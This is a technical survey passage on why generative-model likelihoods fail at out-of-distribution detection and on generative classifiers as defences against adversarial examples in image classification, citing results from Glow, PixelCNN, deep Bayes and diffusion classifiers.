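Glow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and only 2.389 on house numbers. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the gap comes to about 3,300 bits, which means the unfamiliar images had a likelihood roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher. The whole histogram of house-number likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few outliers can't account for the gap. A detector that flags low likelihoods would do much worse here than one that flags images at random.

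Other pairs of datasets gave the same result. Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST scored 2.958 bits per dimension on Fashion-MNIST test images and 1.833 on MNIST digits, where a lower score means a higher likelihood. After training on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, it assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces. After training on ImageNet, it assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet. The effect also appeared in a PixelCNN, the kind of model used in PixelDefend, and in a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into short random codes and gives an approximate likelihood. Averaging five Glow models changed almost nothing, and the gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.

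The effect is not symmetric. A Glow model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood, as it should. Likelihood tends to work in this direction, from simple images to more complicated ones, and Song and colleagues' comparison of MNIST digits with house numbers also goes this way.

### Variance and complexity

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the mean and variance of the pixel values. They expand log p(x) to second order around the average image. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have roughly the same average image, so the first-order terms cancel and the difference depends on the variances. For a version of Glow whose stretching term is the same for every image, they get

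E_SVHN[log p] − E_CIFAR[log p] ≈ (1/2σ²) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

Here σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian, and α₁, α₂ and α₃, one for each colour channel, depend on the network's weights. The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance, summed over the image, exceeds SVHN's. Because they are positive and the α terms are squared, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights. In the paper's words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The density falls with distance from the average image, and SVHN's house numbers stay closer to the average than CIFAR-10's pictures do.

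They tested this by making images greyer, which moves every pixel towards the middle of the scale and reduces the variance. This raised the likelihood of both datasets. However, the approximation is crude, and the formula doesn't cover PixelCNNs or the standard Glow, where the effect also occurs.

Variance probably doesn't fully explain the result either. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) scored eleven other datasets with models trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single random colour were the most likely. Their colours are uniform over the whole scale, which gives a summed variance of about 85 per channel, compared with 59 to 68 for CIFAR-10. By the variance argument, they should be less likely than CIFAR-10 images.

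Serrà and colleagues instead attribute the higher likelihood to low complexity, measured by an image's size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 across all the datasets. They also averaged random noise over increasingly large blocks and found that the likelihood rose. This is weaker evidence because averaging noise also lowers its variance. The single-colour images separate the two explanations better, and they favour complexity.

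### High density and typical images

A high density does not make an image typical, even under a perfectly accurate model. Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image. Its log-density is

log p(x) = constant − ‖x‖²/2

which is highest at the centre. The squared length ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 independent terms that average 1, so it is close to 3,072 for nearly every sample. Samples therefore lie about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the centre, and almost all of them fall between 53 and 58. The density at the centre exceeds the density at a typical sample by 3072/2 = 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm), or about 0.72 bits per dimension. Yet the centre is not a place where samples occur. The volume available at distance r grows as r³⁰⁷¹, and this outweighs the fall in density until r reaches about 55.

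Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that image models behave similarly. A model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, although it gives house numbers a higher likelihood than its training images. They therefore test whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual value. For a batch of M images, they compute

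ε̂ = | (1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the model's entropy, which they estimate by averaging −log p over the training images. They flag the batch if ε̂ exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they draw many batches from held-out familiar images and take the value that 99% of those batches stay below.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while it flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It failed with Glow trained on CelebA because the model gave faces and CIFAR-10 images almost the same distribution of likelihoods, and even large batches didn't help. With the CIFAR-10 model, the test also flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches of 150 images, though the two datasets are so similar that they are hard to tell apart.

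### Comparing two models

Another correction divides the likelihood by that of a second model. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that an image consists of a background and a meaningful part, and that the background dominates the likelihood. In their Fashion-MNIST experiment, the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-likelihood. They train a background model on copies of the training images in which they have replaced some values at random, typically 10% to 20%. The damage destroys the objects but leaves the general statistics. The score is

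LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

where θ is the ordinary model and θ₀ the background model. A low score suggests an unfamiliar input. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

For PixelCNN++ models trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio raised the area under the ROC curve for SVHN from 0.095 to 0.931. For MNIST against Fashion-MNIST, the area rose from 0.089 to 0.994. Ren and colleagues also tested bacterial DNA, using classes discovered before 2011 as familiar data and classes discovered after 2016 as unfamiliar data. The raw likelihood of the DNA mostly followed its share of the bases G and C, and the gain was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755. They tuned the amount of damage with other unfamiliar data, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 for the SVHN test. A defender who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar data to expect may choose the amount less well, although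 simulated data can be used for tuning.

Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor in place of the second model. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension, their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with the first term also in bits per dimension. A high score means that a general-purpose compressor describes the image better than the trained model does, so the image is probably unfamiliar. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The two-sided column measures how far an image's log-likelihood lies from the average, which amounts to a typicality test on one image.

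| Unfamiliar images | Low likelihood | Large compressed size | Two-sided likelihood | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.832 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.526 | 0.483 | 0.540 | 0.535 |
| CelebA | 0.624 | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.776 |
| Traffic signs | 0.599 | 0.357 | 0.657 | 0.870 |
| Uniform noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

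On SVHN, a trained neural network does hardly better than the size of a compressed file. The correction fixes the worst cases but performs close to chance on CIFAR-100, which shares some kinds of object with the training set. Results can depend heavily on the choice of compressor, although Serrà and colleagues call their score parameter-free. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the area under the ROC curve for MNIST was 0.493 with JPEG2000, 0.841 with PNG and 0.997 with FLIF, a newer format.

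Comparisons between these corrections need care. Serrà and colleagues list the typicality test's 0.42 on SVHN alongside areas under the ROC curve, but in the original paper 0.42 is the share of pairs that the test flagged. WAIC, an ensemble score, subtracts the variance of several models' log-likelihoods from their mean. Its inventors reported perfect separation of SVHN from CIFAR-10 and an area under the curve of 0.766 for MNIST against Fashion-MNIST, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate its performance, and Ren and colleagues measured 0.221 on the MNIST task with their own models.

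*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity also strongly affects the parts of a diffusion model's likelihood estimate that come from low noise levels. It proposed a complexity-corrected likelihood ratio for diffusion models.

### Density depends on the representation

One might hope that better models will eventually make the corrections unnecessary. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that they won't, because a density depends on how one writes the data down. If y is an invertible function of a single number x, then

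p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |dy/dx|

Suppose x follows a standard Gaussian and y is the fraction of the distribution that lies below x, so y is uniform between 0 and 1. The density of x is about 3,000 times lower at 4 than at 0, but the corresponding values of y have the same density. The two variables contain the same information, so whether 4 has an unusually low density depends on which one we use.

Suppose image brightness v runs from 0 to 1 and every value is converted to v^2.2, roughly the step from stored pixel values to physical light. The conversion multiplies the density by about 7.2 at v = 0.1 and divides it by about 1.9 at v = 0.9. The difference in log-likelihood between a uniformly dark image at the first value and a uniformly bright one at the second therefore shifts by 3.8 bits per dimension, over three times the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Using density to detect anomalies thus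 assumes that the chosen representation is the right one for the task. Le Lan and Dinh ask researchers to state such assumptions openly.

The argument about coordinates applies to continuous densities. A PixelCNN with 256 discrete outputs assigns probabilities instead, and these don't change when the 256 values are renamed one for one. Such a PixelCNN also gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, so the choice of coordinates can't be the only cause of the failure.

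Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, direct most of their criticism at detectors built on classifiers, but their objection to generative models is more basic than Le Lan and Dinh's. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x comes from another source are proportional to

p(x | other source) / p(x | training source)

This ratio doesn't depend on the representation, because a change of coordinates affects both densities equally. A generative model supplies only the denominator. Using raw likelihood means treating the numerator as constant, as if unfamiliar images were uniform noise. Uniform noise is the one case in the table that raw likelihood handles perfectly. Ren's background model and Serrà's compressor are two guesses at the numerator, so it makes sense that their success varies with the unfamiliar data.

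In one of Li and colleagues' examples, familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A detector that uses the exact density of the familiar data has an area under the ROC curve of 0.855. Moving the model's mean towards minus infinity makes it describe the data very badly, yet the area rises to 0.921. The wrong model ranks points by how far they lie to the right, which is the best ranking here but would be the worst if the unfamiliar data had mean −2.

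### Tabular data and EEG recordings

The failure may be largely specific to images and similar data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared a flow's raw likelihood with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The likelihood had the best average area under the ROC curve, 0.858, and the best average rank. They attribute the difference from images to dimension and correlation. Most of these tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and columns are usually less correlated than neighbouring pixels.

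However, "rarely" depends on how they define a failure. They count one only if enough of the other detectors beat the flow and each does so by a substantial margin. On the yeast dataset, the flow's area was below 0.5, which means that anomalies tended to get higher likelihoods than normal data. This didn't count as a failure because only 7 of the 13 other detectors did better, and one of them led by just 0.0002. Most of the other detectors were also below 0.5, so the dataset may be hard. The flow's good average results are more convincing than the count of failures.

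Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, produces data much more like images. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained a flow-based model on two-second segments from 19 channels, or 3,800 values each. They then altered test segments in ways that could happen in a clinic, such as a wrong filter setting. Signal in the Noise, a method that Bomatter and Gouk developed with a co-author, runs the generative model backwards and checks whether the resulting noise looks Gaussian. The areas under the ROC curve include these:

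| Alteration | Raw likelihood | Typicality | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove frequencies above 45 Hz | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.822 |
| Remove frequencies above 30 Hz | 0.246 | 0.649 | 0.986 |
| Remove frequencies above 15 Hz | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| Remove frequencies below 8 Hz | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.872 |
| Shuffle all channels | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.942 |
| Use a different reference electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.998 |

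The more high-frequency detail the filter removes, the higher the likelihood the model assigns to the recording. This fits the complexity explanation, since a smoother signal is easier to predict. Testing for typicality corrects the extreme case but does slightly worse than raw likelihood where raw likelihood already works. Signal in the Noise had the highest area under the curve in every test on this dataset, though its developers also designed the benchmark.

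Detection also helped with diagnosis. A classifier that separates normal from abnormal EEGs was 80.5% accurate on unaltered recordings and 67.5% accurate when half of the recordings had the wrong sampling rate. Rejecting inputs with Signal in the Noise brought accuracy back to 80.7% on the 49.5% of recordings that weren't rejected. Detectors that used the classifier's outputs were mostly close to chance at finding altered recordings, as one would expect from Li and colleagues' criticism.

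### Likelihood, sample quality and detection

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge showed in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) that a high likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for good-looking samples.

A mixture shows how far apart the two can be. Let p be an excellent image model and q a source of pure noise, and define

p′(x) = 0.01 · p(x) + 0.99 · q(x)

The mixture p′ draws 99% of its samples from noise and 1% from p. Because p′(x) is at least 0.01 · p(x), the log-likelihood of an image falls by at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.002 bits per dimension, far less than the usual differences between published models. Conversely, a program that returns random training photographs produces perfect samples but assigns a probability of zero to every new photograph.

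A defender can't choose a detector by looking at its samples or its likelihood in bits per dimension, because neither guarantees good detection. The Glow that failed to detect house numbers (SVHN) produced good samples and had a competitive likelihood on CIFAR-10. When Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to features from an ImageNet classifier and then made the fit steadily worse, detection steadily improved. Among flows of several sizes trained on CelebA, a better likelihood on faces didn't consistently help to detect CIFAR-10 images. Larger models did help Serrà and colleagues, whose corrected score for SVHN rose from 0.765 with a small Glow to 0.950 with a larger one. Better density estimates may therefore help when there is something sensible to compare them with.

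### From unfamiliar images to adversarial examples

Nalisnick and colleagues explicitly separate their question from adversarial attacks. An adversarial example with a budget of 8 has nearly the same objects, background and contrast as the original photograph. House numbers get a high likelihood because they are simpler than CIFAR-10 images, whereas standard attacks add fine, irregular patterns that make an image harder to predict. The house-number result therefore doesn't imply that a likelihood detector will miss ordinary adversarial examples. Uesato and colleagues' PixelCNN caught nearly all the adversarial examples made by PGD until the attacker took its score into account.

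A high likelihood is still weak evidence that an image is safe to classify. House numbers are off the CIFAR-10 manifold by any reasonable standard, yet the models gave them higher likelihoods than real CIFAR-10 images. So a likelihood threshold could miss adversarial examples even if every one of them were off the manifold. PixelDefend's one-sided sensitivity comes from the same property of the models. The problem is probably worse when attackers build images from scratch, because they can choose plain backgrounds and smooth textures without having to stay within a perturbation budget.

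The corrections need to be tested against adaptive attacks designed for them before anyone relies on them for security. Using batches makes a typicality test easier to evade, because one adversarial image among nine ordinary ones shifts the batch average by only a tenth of its own deviation. The likelihood ratio is computed from two neural networks, so it is differentiable, and an attacker can add it to the loss much as Uesato and colleagues added the likelihood. A file compressor has no useful gradient, but an attacker can still use SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the scores alone.

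The complexity correction could weaken a detector like PixelDefend's. Noise-like perturbations make an image both less likely and harder to compress, and S subtracts one effect from the other, which would cancel some of the evidence used to detect the standard attacks. Cancellation can also help a defender when a model gives a separate likelihood for each class, because a plain background that raises all of them equally doesn't change which one is highest.

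## Classifiers built from class-conditional generative models

PixelDefend's density model and its classifier are separate networks, so the density model may accept an image that the classifier mislabels. A generative classifier uses one model for both jobs. For each class y it learns p(x|y), the distribution of inputs in that class, and Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into class probabilities:

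p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) · p(y′)

where the sum runs over all classes y′. If the classes are equally common, the classifier picks the one under which the image is most likely. Suppose an image costs 9,000 bits under "cat" and 9,010 bits under "dog". The odds in favour of "cat" are then 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one. An ordinary classifier, which researchers call discriminative, learns p(y|x) directly and never has to model the images.

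The denominator of Bayes' rule is p(x), the likelihood of the image whatever its class, so a generative classifier also produces a score that can be used to detect adversarial examples. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, give the example of a cat picture that an attacker has altered until the classifier labels it "dog". Either the picture is now ambiguous or, under a perfect model, its joint probability with the label "dog" is much lower than normal. The system could reject it in either case. The main drawback is that classification is slow, because the classifier has to compute a likelihood for every class.

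### The deep Bayes classifier

Li and colleagues built their classifiers, which they call deep Bayes, from variational autoencoders. They compared several ways of connecting the image x, the label y and the short random code z, and the most robust was generally

p(x, z, y) = p(z) · p(y|z) · p(x|z)

One network predicts the label from the code, and another reconstructs the image from the same code. To score a class, the classifier samples ten codes from an encoder given the image and that class. It then averages the joint probability over these codes, weighting each one to correct for how likely the encoder was to produce it.

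The classifier comes with three rejection rules:

- Marginal detection rejects an image if −log p(x) is too high.
- Logit detection rejects it if −log p(x, y) is too high for the predicted label y, compared with training images of that class.
- Divergence detection compares the classifier's output probabilities with the average output for training images of the predicted class, and rejects the image if the two differ too much.

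Li and colleagues set each threshold to reject 5% of clean training images. Only the marginal and logit rules use the density model; divergence detection works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

On MNIST, the best model kept 29.7% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3, while three other generative versions kept between 2.3% and 7.4%. For natural images, Li and colleagues used only the aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. The best model classified 83.9% of these images correctly when they were attacked at a budget of 0.05. The results depended heavily on the attack. On MNIST at budgets up to 0.3, the best model's accuracy was 30.8% under PGD but 5.0% under a version of the repeated sign method with momentum.

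Divergence detection caught more than 95% of the Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST. The marginal and logit rules, which rely on the density model, caught MNIST attacks with budgets of 0.3 or more. They failed on natural images of aeroplanes and frogs at a budget of 0.1, although the changes were already visible, and built-in detection would have been most useful on natural images. The attacker in these tests didn't know about the detector. Li and colleagues also tried one attack on the classifier and detector together, which evaded detection more often but fooled the classifier less often.

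They restricted the task to two classes because two of their fully generative models scored below 50% on clean CIFAR-10 images. For all ten classes, they modelled the distribution of features from a VGG network instead of the pixels. This brought clean accuracy to about 90%, and the combined system resisted attacks much better than VGG alone.

### What remained after the 2020 re-test

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and circumvented all of them, even though almost all of the defences' inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. To attack deep Bayes, they used the released code and models, with perturbation budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

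Longer PGD runs made little difference at first. Random perturbations worked better, and after a few thousand tries per image the MNIST accuracy fell below 50%. This was partly because the classifier draws random codes, so it mislabels even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image until the classifier made a mistake. Drawing more codes would fix this but slow the classifier down.

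To find perturbations that work more reliably, Tramèr and colleagues examined the four terms in the class score: the quality of the reconstruction, the fit between code and label, and two measures of how plausible the code is. Only the label term differed much between classes. When they ran PGD on that term alone and averaged over 100 codes instead of ten, accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets. The label term comes from p(y|z), which is in effect an ordinary discriminative classifier applied to the code. The density model contributed little to the decision, so there was little reason to expect it to make the decision robust.

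The divergence detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though they weren't designed to evade it. To fool the classifier and the detector together, Tramèr and colleagues chose a clean image from another class and perturbed the input until its VGG features matched that image's. This succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. Everything after the VGG network depends only on the features, so the marginal and logit rules should also accept a close match. On MNIST, each attack succeeded with 90% probability, rising to 100% once the attackers fixed the classifier's random draws.

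Deep Bayes passed one of the usual checks for obfuscated gradients: white-box attacks did better than black-box ones, including SPSA, which left the best MNIST model with 79.0% accuracy. It failed another check because a perturbation budget of 0.5 on MNIST didn't bring accuracy to zero. At that budget an attacker can turn any digit into a uniform grey square, so a strong attack should succeed on nearly every image.

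### From robust detection to robust classification

The reported detection rates were implausible even without a new attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that a detector robust at a budget of ε yields a classifier that has no reject option and is robust at ε/2. A detector is robust on an image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε.

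Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, to x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that the detector accepts, and output the label it gives there.

The search always finds an accepted image, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. By the triangle inequality, every image within ε/2 of x̂ lies within ε of x, so if the detector accepts it, it also labels it correctly. The same argument in coding theory shows that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

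The proof requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. ℓ∞ and ℓ2 do, but the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not. The search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network, so nobody can build a practical classifier this way. However, the construction needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr points to evidence that robust classifiers are held back by a lack of data rather than computation, and concludes that even an inefficient robust classifier would be a breakthrough. He concedes that nobody knows whether extra computation could help.

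He calculated that the deep Bayes results imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 80% on CIFAR-10 at 26/255. They would then imply a classifier with 80% robust accuracy at 13/255, where the best adversarially trained classifier he tested reached 44%. Twelve of the fourteen detectors he examined implied a similarly large improvement. This reading is somewhat harsh on Li and colleagues, who tested a fixed set of attacks and wrote that they did not claim robustness to all others. The calculation is still a useful check on newer detectors. A reported result above 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 would imply a better classifier than any on the 2026 leaderboard.

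The reduction also works in reverse, so a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields an inefficient detector that is robust at ε, but the detector's accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern well. Tramèr compares a classifier with 39% guaranteed accuracy at 4/255 to a detector with 37% at 8/255. The option to reject inputs seems to let a defence tolerate perturbations roughly twice as large.

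### What a label is worth in bits

Li and colleagues turned to VGG features because purely generative models classified CIFAR-10 images badly. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, trace this to maximum likelihood training. The loss for an image and its label splits into two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

A model that ignores the label and gives all ten classes equal probability needs log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, to encode the label. A perfect classifier needs none, so learning the classes can save at most 3.3 bits. At 3.47 bits per dimension, encoding the image itself takes about 10,700 bits. Reducing that by 0.1% through better pixel prediction would save 10.7 bits, about three times as much as perfect classification.

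Confident mistakes further reduce the benefit of learning the classes. If a model gives the true class a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on one image, it loses 100 bits, which cancels the gain from classifying 30 others perfectly. When the class is uncertain, a model loses fewer bits on average by keeping its class probabilities nearly equal.

Fetaya and colleagues tested this with a version of Glow that has a separate Gaussian for each class in its latent space. They then gave the classification loss extra weight and tried a "split" version that reserves a small part of the latent vector for the label. They also added a PixelCNN++ with one mixture component per class to the experiments.

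| Model and dataset | Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, MNIST | Likelihood only | 96.9% | 0.95 |
| Glow, MNIST | Split | 99.3% | 1.00 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | Likelihood only | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | Extra weight on classification | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | Split | 84.0% | 3.53 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | Likelihood only | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | Extra weight on classification | 85.8% | 3.34 |

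Raising Glow's accuracy from 56.8% to 84.0% worsened its likelihood by 0.06 bits per dimension, or 184 bits per image, which is over fifty times the number of bits that knowing the label can save. A perfect model would have both the best likelihood and the best accuracy, but these networks seem to lack the capacity for both. Accuracy also depends on how the label enters the model. Li and colleagues mention a conditional PixelCNN++ that reached 72.4%.

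The same arithmetic undermines logit detection. A model needs a log-likelihood gap of only about 20 bits between the true class and each other class to give the true class a probability of 99.999%. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.0065 bits per dimension. Fetaya and colleagues scored test images with the correct label and with the most likely wrong one, and found that the gap was much smaller than the ordinary variation between images. An image of a cat may be a million times less likely with the label "dog" than with the label "cat" and still be accepted by the detector as a normal image of a dog.

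### Two attacks on the same detector

Fetaya and colleagues next tested whether a likelihood threshold would catch attacks on the more accurate Glow models. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack and the boundary attack, which needs only the classifier's decisions. The boundary attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

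Both attacks needed changes to evade the detector. The Carlini–Wagner attack used an extra loss term, max{0, −log p(x′) − T}, which penalises images whose negative log-likelihood exceeds the threshold T. This follows *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten earlier detectors. For the boundary attack, Fetaya and colleagues treated every image above the threshold as an eleventh class, "non-image", and started the attack from a real image of the target class.

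The table gives the share of attacks that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection, shown as a range where the two Glow models differ. The ℓ2 budget was 1.5 for MNIST and 33/255 (0.13) for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, ignoring the detector | 0–1% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, adapted | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Boundary, ignoring the detector | 36–43% | 67–72% |
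| Boundary, adapted | 0% | 100% |

The adapted boundary attack succeeded every time against the CIFAR-10 detector, within about a quarter of the ℓ2 budget on the 2026 leaderboard, even though the detector's threshold was strict enough to reject 21.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. A researcher who tried only Carlini–Wagner would have concluded that the detector worked.

The 0% for MNIST makes the detector look stronger than it is, because an attacker who knows about the detector can still use the attack that ignores it, which went undetected in 36% to 43% of cases. The adapted attack is evidently poor at finding adversarial examples on MNIST. Fetaya and colleagues describe their MNIST models as robust, but the table shows only that these models were harder to fool than the CIFAR-10 ones.

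*Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) shows that a perturbation can also make an ordinary CIFAR-10 image very unlikely under a flow such as Glow. An attacker could use this to make a likelihood-based detector reject legitimate images.

### Why MNIST and CIFAR-10 behave differently

The boundary attack travels between two real images, so Fetaya and colleagues looked at what lies between them. They took pairs from different classes and computed blends

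x_α = α · x₁ + (1 − α) · x₀

for 100 values of α between 0 and 1. On MNIST the likelihood dropped in the middle, and only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs stayed acceptable to the detector all the way. On CIFAR-10 the blends were slightly more likely on average than the real images, and the detector accepted every blend of all 1,179 pairs. The attack could therefore walk from one class to another without ever crossing a region that the detector rejects.

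Fetaya and colleagues explain the difference by how much the label says about the pixels. Knowing that a digit is a 3 determines most of an MNIST image. Knowing that a photograph shows a cat leaves its position, pose and background open. (Blending two unrelated photographs also lowers the contrast, which tends to raise the likelihood, so this may contribute too.)

To test their explanation, they put MNIST digits on greyscale backgrounds from CIFAR-10. The digits were still easy to classify, with 98% accuracy compared with 99% on plain MNIST, but the images were much harder to model, and the negative log-likelihood rose from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per dimension. The likelihood of blends now behaved as it had on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that the backgrounds cause the problem rather than the difficulty of telling the classes apart, although it comes from blends and not from attacks on the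 new dataset.

### Nested shells

One might hope that a sufficiently accurate density model would detect every attack. Fetaya and colleagues rule this out with a counterexample. Let U(a, b) be the uniform distribution over points in d dimensions whose distance from the centre lies between a and b. Two equally common classes have the distributions

p(x|0) = λ₁ · U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₁) · U(1, 1 + Δ)

p(x|1) = λ₂ · U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₂) · U(2, 3)

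Class 0 lies almost entirely in a thin shell around the unit ball, and class 1 in a shell further out. Small shares of each, λ₁ and λ₂, lie inside the ball. The model q gets class 1 exactly right, but spreads class 0 evenly over ball and thin shell:

q(x|0) = U(0, 1 + Δ)

Volume grows as the radius to the power d, so the unit ball takes up (1 + Δ)⁻ᵈ of this region. With Δ = 0.1 and d = 1,000, that fraction is about 4 × 10⁻⁴². The uniform distribution therefore puts almost all of its probability in the shell, as the data distribution does.

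If λ₁ = 10⁻⁶ and λ₂ = 4 × 10⁻³⁹, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch that maximum likelihood minimises, is below 10⁻⁴ nats in both directions, so the model is almost perfect by this measure. A real point inside the ball almost certainly belongs to class 0, because λ₁ is vastly larger than λ₂. However, the model gives class 0 a share of only 4 × 10⁻⁴² there, against 4 × 10⁻³⁹ for class 1, so it favours class 1 by about a thousand to one.

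The attacker takes an ordinary point of class 0 from the thin shell and moves it inwards by at most 0.1, into the ball. The true class stays the same, but the model now misclassifies the point with high confidence. The likelihood rises by a factor of about a thousand, so a detector that looks for low likelihood would not flag the point. The attack works for almost half of all data, because nearly every point of class 0 lies within 0.1 of the ball. Ordinary testing would hardly reveal the flaw, since only one data point in two million comes from inside the ball.

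The example proves that closeness to the data distribution, even in both directions, can't guarantee detection in general. It doesn't show how common such regions are in real images. The construction depends on the geometry of the data, and Fetaya and colleagues leave open whether the model or the data causes the failure. A guarantee might still be possible for data whose classes are well separated, or for a model that is accurate even where data are extremely rare, but no practical number of samples could confirm such accuracy.

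### Diffusion and autoregressive classifiers

Better image models improved accuracy before they improved robustness. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) used score-based models, close relatives of diffusion models, and reached the best CIFAR-10 accuracy of any generative classifier at the time. It found that these classifiers were still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

A more promising result came from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise ε that someone has added to an image. If it also receives a class label, it should predict the noise best when the label is right. The classifier uses the prediction error as a stand-in for the likelihood:

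p(y|x) ∝ exp(−E[w_t · ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²])

Here x_t is the image with noise added at level t, ε_θ is the network's prediction of that noise, w_t weights the noise levels, and the average is over noise levels and random noise. Before classifying the input, the method changes it to make it more likely, much as PixelDefend does. One network predicts the noise for all classes at once, which saves much of the usual computation.

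Chen and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 75.67% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 4.77 points above the best adversarially trained model they compared. They computed gradients through the whole system, either exactly or with BPDA, and passed them to AutoAttack. Their figure is slightly above the 75.28% at the top of the 2026 leaderboard, although the attacks were different. They also prove that an optimal diffusion model would give a completely robust classifier under the usual budgets. But "optimal" means having the lowest possible loss on the test images as well as the training images, so such a model has effectively memorised the test set.

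The 75.67% figure warrants some caution. Dou and colleagues cite several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion models because of obfuscated gradients. Their own tests of purification use 200 PGD steps and average each gradient over 20 random draws. Chen and colleagues partly address this concern, since they used the full gradients and found that these varied very little between draws. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) accepts their empirical results but notes that future adaptive attacks might be stronger, so it looks for mathematical guarantees.

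Researchers have returned to autoregressive classifiers and made them faster. The coarse-to-fine classifier in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* first scores every class using only the image's coarse codes. This rules out most classes, so only a few candidates need the full calculation. On 100 ImageNet classes the method reaches 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a diffusion classifier that needs 89 times as much computation. A standard ResNet-50 reaches 91.9% with about a thousandth of the autoregressive classifier's computation.

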